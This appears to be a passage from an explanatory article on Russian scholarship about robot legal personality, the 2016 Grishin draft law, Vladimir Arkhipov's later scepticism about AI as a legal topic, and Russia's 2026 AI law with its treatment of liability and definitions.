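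Uvarkin (2026), who quotes them both, develops the objection in an article on personal autonomy and the autonomy of AI systems. Engineers call a system autonomous when it carries out a task without step-by-step instructions. People are autonomous in another sense, because they form their own aims and can knowingly break a rule and accept the consequences. Uvarkin argues that no level of problem-solving ability is a reason to treat a system as a subject. If that is right, progress in AI does not by itself weaken the objection, because a more capable system may still have no aims of its own.

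One reply, based on the fiction theory, is that companies do not have wills in Uvarkin's sense either, and the law treats the decisions of their directors and shareholders as the company's will. The draft does something similar by placing a human or corporate controller behind the robot-agent. Uvarkin questions whether the comparison holds at all, since a company is made up of people and an AI system is not. This objection applies less to the Grishin law than it would to a proposal to free robots from their owners, because the law's robot-agents always remain somebody's property.

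Gadzhiev, who was a judge of the Constitutional Court, and Voinikanis give the reply a longer history. The Latin word *persona* meant an actor's mask, and they argue that Roman lawyers used it for a role in legal life and never confused it with the human being. Indian courts recognise Hindu idols as legal persons, with a human caretaker who acts for the idol much as a manager looks after a child's property. Some countries treated ships as legal persons in the early twentieth century to regulate how people behaved towards the ships and one another.

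On this view the question is practical, and legislators should compare the costs and benefits of each way of distributing liability. The European Parliament took a similar position in February 2017, two months after the Russian draft. It held that for now a human, not a robot, must be liable, but suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually become "electronic persons".

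These examples are good evidence that a legal system can give personality to something without a will, but not that it should do so for delivery robots. Ships and idols had property or claims that people found hard to deal with otherwise. Arkhipov and Naumov give no example of a transaction that would go better with the robot as a party, and in the case of the wheel the main effect is to protect the courier company from part of the bill. The company could get the same protection under existing law by setting up a subsidiary to run its robots.

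Arkhipov and Naumov conceded much of this. They wrote that the legal personality of robots was probably not yet so pressing in practice, but that it was useful for developing theory in advance and some aspects of it might already have applications. They left open whether it made sense to give robot-agents even a limited personality. That same year they also published an article in the journal *Zakon* on will and legal personality as theoretical foundations for robotics law. By 2019 Arkhipov thought it was too early to legislate on the question.

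Uvarkin also argues that people become subjects through social relations with one another, and that they do not enter into such relations with an AI system. This is close to the ideas of Arkhipov's own school. Polyakov's principle of mutual recognition seems to lead to the same conclusion, since a delivery robot does not recognise anyone's dignity. The fiction theory avoids this difficulty by treating personality as a tool of legislation, but it is rather different from the account of the subject that Arkhipov learned in St Petersburg.

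Russian scholars still disagree about whether robots can be subjects of law. Channov (2022) distinguishes three approaches to defining a subject of law: anything legislation recognises as one, only a human being, or anything with certain objective features, of which free will is essential. The Grishin law clearly follows the first. Anisimov (2026) was still setting out the arguments for and against nearly ten years after the draft.

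### What became of the draft

A private fund commissioned the draft law, and The Lawyer Mag's *Global giant ponders role of Russian robots* described its main purpose as starting a discussion. The same report said that Dentons had helped a government to draft the regulations and that the government aimed to enact them early the next year, which appears to be a mistake. In February 2017 Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of the State Duma, gave 2022 as the earliest date for robot laws in general.

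The authors called their text a starting point for scholarly and practical discussion, and wrote that they were not offering it as a document legislators could use as it stood. Gadzhiev and Voinikanis understood it the same way.

The draft had some success in starting a discussion. An index of Russian journals lists 24 papers that cite Arkhipov and Naumov. The two lawyers said in 2017 that they were revising the amendments and working on a separate law. Under their plan, the state would first adopt a general policy on robotics, and parliament would then pass a framework law. Changes to the codes and to laws on subjects such as road safety and health care would come next, and ministries would adjust their own regulations last.

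On 28 September 2017 Dentons signed a cooperation agreement with Robopravo, a research centre headed by Andrey Neznamov that studies the regulation of robotics and AI. Naumov and Neznamov then wrote a model international convention on robotics and AI with 42 rules, according to DroneLife. Dentons later said in a press release that the convention built on the work for Grishin Robotics. McNabb (2018), in *The First International Convention on Robotics*, names only Naumov and Neznamov as the convention's authors, so Arkhipov seems not to have had a leading part in it.

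The convention did reach the State Duma, which may have added to the confusion. Neznamov told Realnoe Vremya that his centre had sent it there, to the Foreign Ministry and to Russia's representative at the United Nations. A Duma committee planned to consider it in the first half of 2018. There is no sign that anyone introduced the Grishin law itself as a bill.

Parliament did not pass a similar law in the next few years either. Tikhomirov and Nanba (2020) found that Russian regulation of robots was still fragmentary and rested mostly on technical standards, presidential decrees and government documents. For example, the government had allowed trials of highly automated vehicles on public roads in Moscow and Tatarstan without deciding whether a robot could be a party to legal relations. In June 2021 a law journal published *Draft of a Federal Law "On circulation of robots and their components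 (modules)"*. Its abstract described it as the first draft law on robotics in Russia, although there had been one in 2016.

The state took a step similar to the first one Arkhipov and Naumov had recommended. The economy ministry drafted a general concept for regulating AI and robotics and sent it to the cabinet, Made in Russia reported. But legislators have not taken up the idea of a robot-agent. Under Russia's new AI law, according to Pepeliaev Group, duties fall mainly on developers of large models, who can only be individual entrepreneurs or legal entities.

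## What has he said about AI and law since then?

By December 2025, nine years after drafting the Grishin law, Arkhipov had become sceptical about the whole subject. When the journal *Zakon* interviewed him and asked about the use of AI in law, he answered that legal questions about AI were largely a matter of fashion, though he had spent a good deal of time on them and published several works with Naumov. He saw AI as only a way of processing information, so he did not believe it would fundamentally change what law is. He thought the legal problems were mostly technical.

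The interviewer asked whether this meant that AI could not replace justice, and Arkhipov said he did not believe it could. He said that in a couple of years people might stop talking about AI because it would have taken its place among other information technologies. Five years earlier, people had been saying that NFTs had "abolished" copyright. He also predicted, in what he called a provocative joke, that people would forget about AI once its marketing budget ran out. He granted that AI produces excellent results, but only if the user supplies exact data, examples and prompts. He and his colleagues at Denuo had concluded that no lawyer in their right mind would trust a neural network to draw up a deal worth many billions.

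Earlier in the interview he had been less dismissive of one kind of AI. He gave disputes over autopilots as an example of cases that do need theory, because they raise the question of legal personality. He didn't elaborate, but the difficulty is that many rules about cars apply to the driver, and a self-driving car may not have one. These disputes are becoming less hypothetical. In *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025) count three Russian "regulatory sandboxes", schemes that let companies test a technology under special rules, for driverless vehicles.

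Arkhipov still works on AI regulation. In June 2025 St Petersburg University described him as head of the legal group at its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Data Science. According to Denuo, he also belongs to the AI Alliance's commission for implementing Russia's AI Ethics Code and to several of its working groups. The code is voluntary, but Neznamov and colleagues describe ethical rules as one of the three parts of Russia's approach, alongside statutes and technical standards.

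### Did he change his mind?

In 2017 he and Naumov warned that the time to regulate robots was running out. That urgency is hard to reconcile with the view that legal questions about AI are largely a fashion.

Part of the difference comes from the subject. The 2017 article was about robots, which can physically hurt people. The journal's 2025 question was about AI in law, which probably means programs that search, draft and advise. Someone can consistently worry about robots and be unimpressed by these programs. The remark about autopilots fits this reading, because a self-driving car would count as a robot under the 2017 definition.

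His view on legal personality has hardly changed. He did not think it a pressing practical question in 2017 or 2019. If anything, he treats it as slightly more practical in the 2025 interview, where he mentions it as something a lawyer might face in a real dispute.

A "technical" question may still be urgent and involve a lot of money, such as which of four companies pays for a faulty program, and much of the Grishin law dealt with questions of this kind. However, he no longer says that time is running out. If AI is going to become just another information technology, the legal "patches" he once complained of may be enough. He seems to have changed his mind about how unusual and urgent AI is, while remaining cautious about legal personality throughout. He did not explain the change to *Zakon* or mention the Grishin law.

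### Could AI change what law is?

Arkhipov's claim about the nature of law does not depend on how capable AI becomes. In the interview, he described law as a simplified model of reality that people have agreed on or somebody has imposed on them. Nobody is a seller or an author by nature. Each role covers a small part of a person so that rules can deal with it. A program that drafts excellent contracts does not change this, because buyers and sellers still have obligations to one another. To refute Arkhipov, a critic would have to show that machines had themselves become parties to legal relations.

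His own theory gives one reason for doubt, though. Earlier in the same interview he argued that the medium people use shapes what they say. He repeated a suggestion by the philosopher Valery Savchuk that Friedrich Nietzsche wrote *The Gay Science* in short, abrupt sentences because of the limits of his typewriter. Arkhipov then applied the idea to law, arguing that if law is communication and form affects content, the quality of the communication must affect the content of law. By that reasoning, a program that drafts statutes and judgments can presumably affect the content of law too.

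He could reply that the content of law may change while its nature stays the same. That is consistent, but it makes the claim rather modest, because it would hold even if AI changed what the rules say, how long they are and who writes them.

The comparison with NFTs is also weaker for law than for many other fields. Arkhipov told *Zakon* that working at the university's AI centre had led him to think of natural language as the mathematics of the social sciences. An NFT is an entry in a digital register, whereas a language model works directly with the language in which lawyers write statutes, contracts and judgments.

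### Would anyone trust it with a judgment or a deal?

Arkhipov gave no separate reason for thinking that AI cannot replace justice before moving on to his forecast. His theory suggests one, since on his account law depends on shared common sense and on people recognising one another. On this view, even a program that correctly predicted every court decision might not be doing what a judge does.

The argument is less persuasive for routine cases, which by Arkhipov's own estimate make up most legal work. A program could prepare decisions in many of these cases for a judge to approve, which would change the judge's job considerably without abolishing it.

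Legislators will partly decide how far this goes. Russian personal data law generally forbids basing decisions with legal consequences for a person solely on automated processing of their data, unless the person consents in writing, as the law firm BGP Litigation explains in *Закон об ИИ в России* ("The AI law in Russia", 2026). A rule like this can keep a human involved however good the programs become, but parliament can relax it.

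Lawyers have made similar points since. The legal news agency RAPSI reported that an expert at the St Petersburg International Legal Forum in June 2026 said AI produces only an imitation of a plausible answer, so in law a person must remain able to check the result. This claim is weaker than Arkhipov's about large deals, because a lawyer could still let AI write any draft the lawyer is able to check.

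Much depends on what he meant by trusting a neural network with the deal. If he meant signing its drafts unreviewed, few partners would do that with a junior colleague's work either. If he meant having lawyers review its drafts, the answer depends on how many mistakes it makes and how long lawyers take to find them, and he gave no evidence on either. His colleagues also have a financial interest in the answer, since clients pay firms like theirs to do this work.

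His remark about exact prompts has become outdated more quickly. In December 2026 the law professor Viktor Vaipan wrote in the magazine *Profile* that AI agents were becoming active participants in the economy, able to act without direct human control. An agent can look up missing information and correct some of its own mistakes, so the user does not have to supply everything at the start. The quality of the result now depends less on the wording of the request, though a lawyer would still want to check any contract it drafts.

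### The AI bill of March 2026

Neznamov and colleagues list the Grishin law as the first of several attempts at a general AI law, and in 2025 they found that Russia still had none. On 18 March 2026, three months after the interview, the Ministry of Digital Development published a draft and invited comments until 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law*.

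The draft had no equivalent of the robot-agent. Its four main roles, as Soloviova describes them in *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation* (2026), all belong to people or organisations. The developer designs, trains or modifies a model, the operator runs an AI system, the owner holds the rights to an AI service, and the user uses that service.

BGP Litigation lists their duties. Developers would have to remove features that could lead to discrimination, model the likely risks, and document how the model works and what its limits are. Operators would have to test whether their systems could be used unlawfully, keep a record of incidents, and suspend a system at once if it threatened life, health or property. Service owners would have to tell people they were dealing with AI, unless this was obvious, and label synthetic audio and video. Users would be forbidden to bypass the safety mechanisms.

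The draft also let people whose rights were at stake in an autonomous decision ask for an explanation and a human review. In cases chosen by the government, customers could insist on service without AI. BGP Litigation expected this to be expensive, since most companies that had introduced AI had already cut back their human service.

The draft assigned liability along what the firm calls a chain, in which each party answers for the stage it could influence. Suppose a clinic runs a diagnostic system and a defect in it harms a patient. The developer and the clinic would each be liable if it could have found the defect with reasonable care, unless it had taken measures to prevent the harm. If the clinic paid, it could recover the money from the developer by proving that the defect was the developer's fault.

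But operators were not liable for hidden defects. If nobody could reasonably have discovered this one, the patient would get nothing under the draft and would have to look for another basis for a claim in civil law. People injured by dangerous robots were better off under the Grishin law, because the holder had to pay without proof of fault. BGP Litigation also pointed out that courts would need specialists to work out where in the chain a model had gone wrong, and that Russia had no case law on such disputes. These problems are technical in Arkhipov's sense, but not easy to solve.

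### What parliament passed instead

Most of this was cut. The president's council on civil legislation objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The ministry's text would have protected original works however much AI contributed to them. www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth* (2026) reported that by June the draft had shrunk to 13 pages and 13 articles. The liability provisions were gone, and labelling had become optional.

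The State Duma passed the new version on 8 July and the president signed it on 26 July, the state broadcaster Vesti reported. Its first provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and others follow in March 2027. The law covers only large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It mainly offers state support to Russian developers. In return, they must keep their models secure, set rules for operating them and document their limitations.

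Elena Butaeva, a legal scholar in Kaliningrad, complained in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* that the law now has no provisions on users, although users, owners and developers all need defined rights and duties. It also leaves liability to existing law. In 2019, Arkhipov had thought liability was the only question about robots that was ready for legislation.

Denuo's note on the law is unsigned, so it may not give Arkhipov's opinion, but his interview with *Zakon* suggests what he might think. He said that a statute should not be an instruction manual and that legislators everywhere were turning statutes into one. He prefers statutes that leave details to subordinate regulations in public law, and general rules that scholars and courts develop in private law. The July law is closer to this than the March draft, which had long lists of duties, but the July law may also leave an injured patient unsure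 whom to sue.

The law also gives Russia a general legal definition of AI, which drafters of such laws find hard to write. The Moskva news agency quotes it as a set of technological solutions that imitate human cognitive functions and, in specific tasks, achieve results comparable to or better than those of human intellectual work. Arkhipov's phrase, a way of processing information, is too broad for a legal definition because it also covers a spreadsheet. The statute's comparison with humans narrows this but is hard to apply, since a pocket calculator is better than most people at arithmetic. In practice, what the law covers depends largely on the number of parameters, because an engineer can check it.

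Arkhipov and Naumov defined a robot partly by its ability to determine its own actions. The new definition of a large model, as reported in Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), refers instead to "targets set by a human operator". Defining a model as a tool for other people's aims makes it harder to argue that it is a subject of law.

### The forecast, one year on

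Arkhipov predicted that people would stop talking about AI within a couple of years, so his forecast runs until about the end of 2027. So far it shows no sign of coming true. In July the speaker of the Duma said that deputies would have to return to the law's main provisions before the end of the year, according to the Duma's announcement. On 27 November the digital ministry's draft regulations for large models were open for public discussion, Life.ru reported. The same week, Ekaterina Torkunova, a professor at the diplomatic university MGIMO, proposed a separate criminal offence for crimes committed with AI, RAPSI reported. The law's transition period for existing systems lasts until September 2032, so legislators evidently expect people to keep discussing AI for some time.

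Russia is not unusual in this. The Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026) cites an OECD count of more than 80 legal acts on AI worldwide.

The joke also implies a different future from the serious forecast. People stopped talking about NFTs because most found little use for them. If AI were going the same way, companies would be giving it up, but BGP Litigation describes it as deeply embedded in customer service at banks, telephone companies and online shops. That growing use is compatible with Arkhipov's serious forecast that AI would become an ordinary information technology. People could then lose interest in AI as a topic while legal disputes about it multiplied, much as happened with the internet, which has supplied a good part of his own practice.
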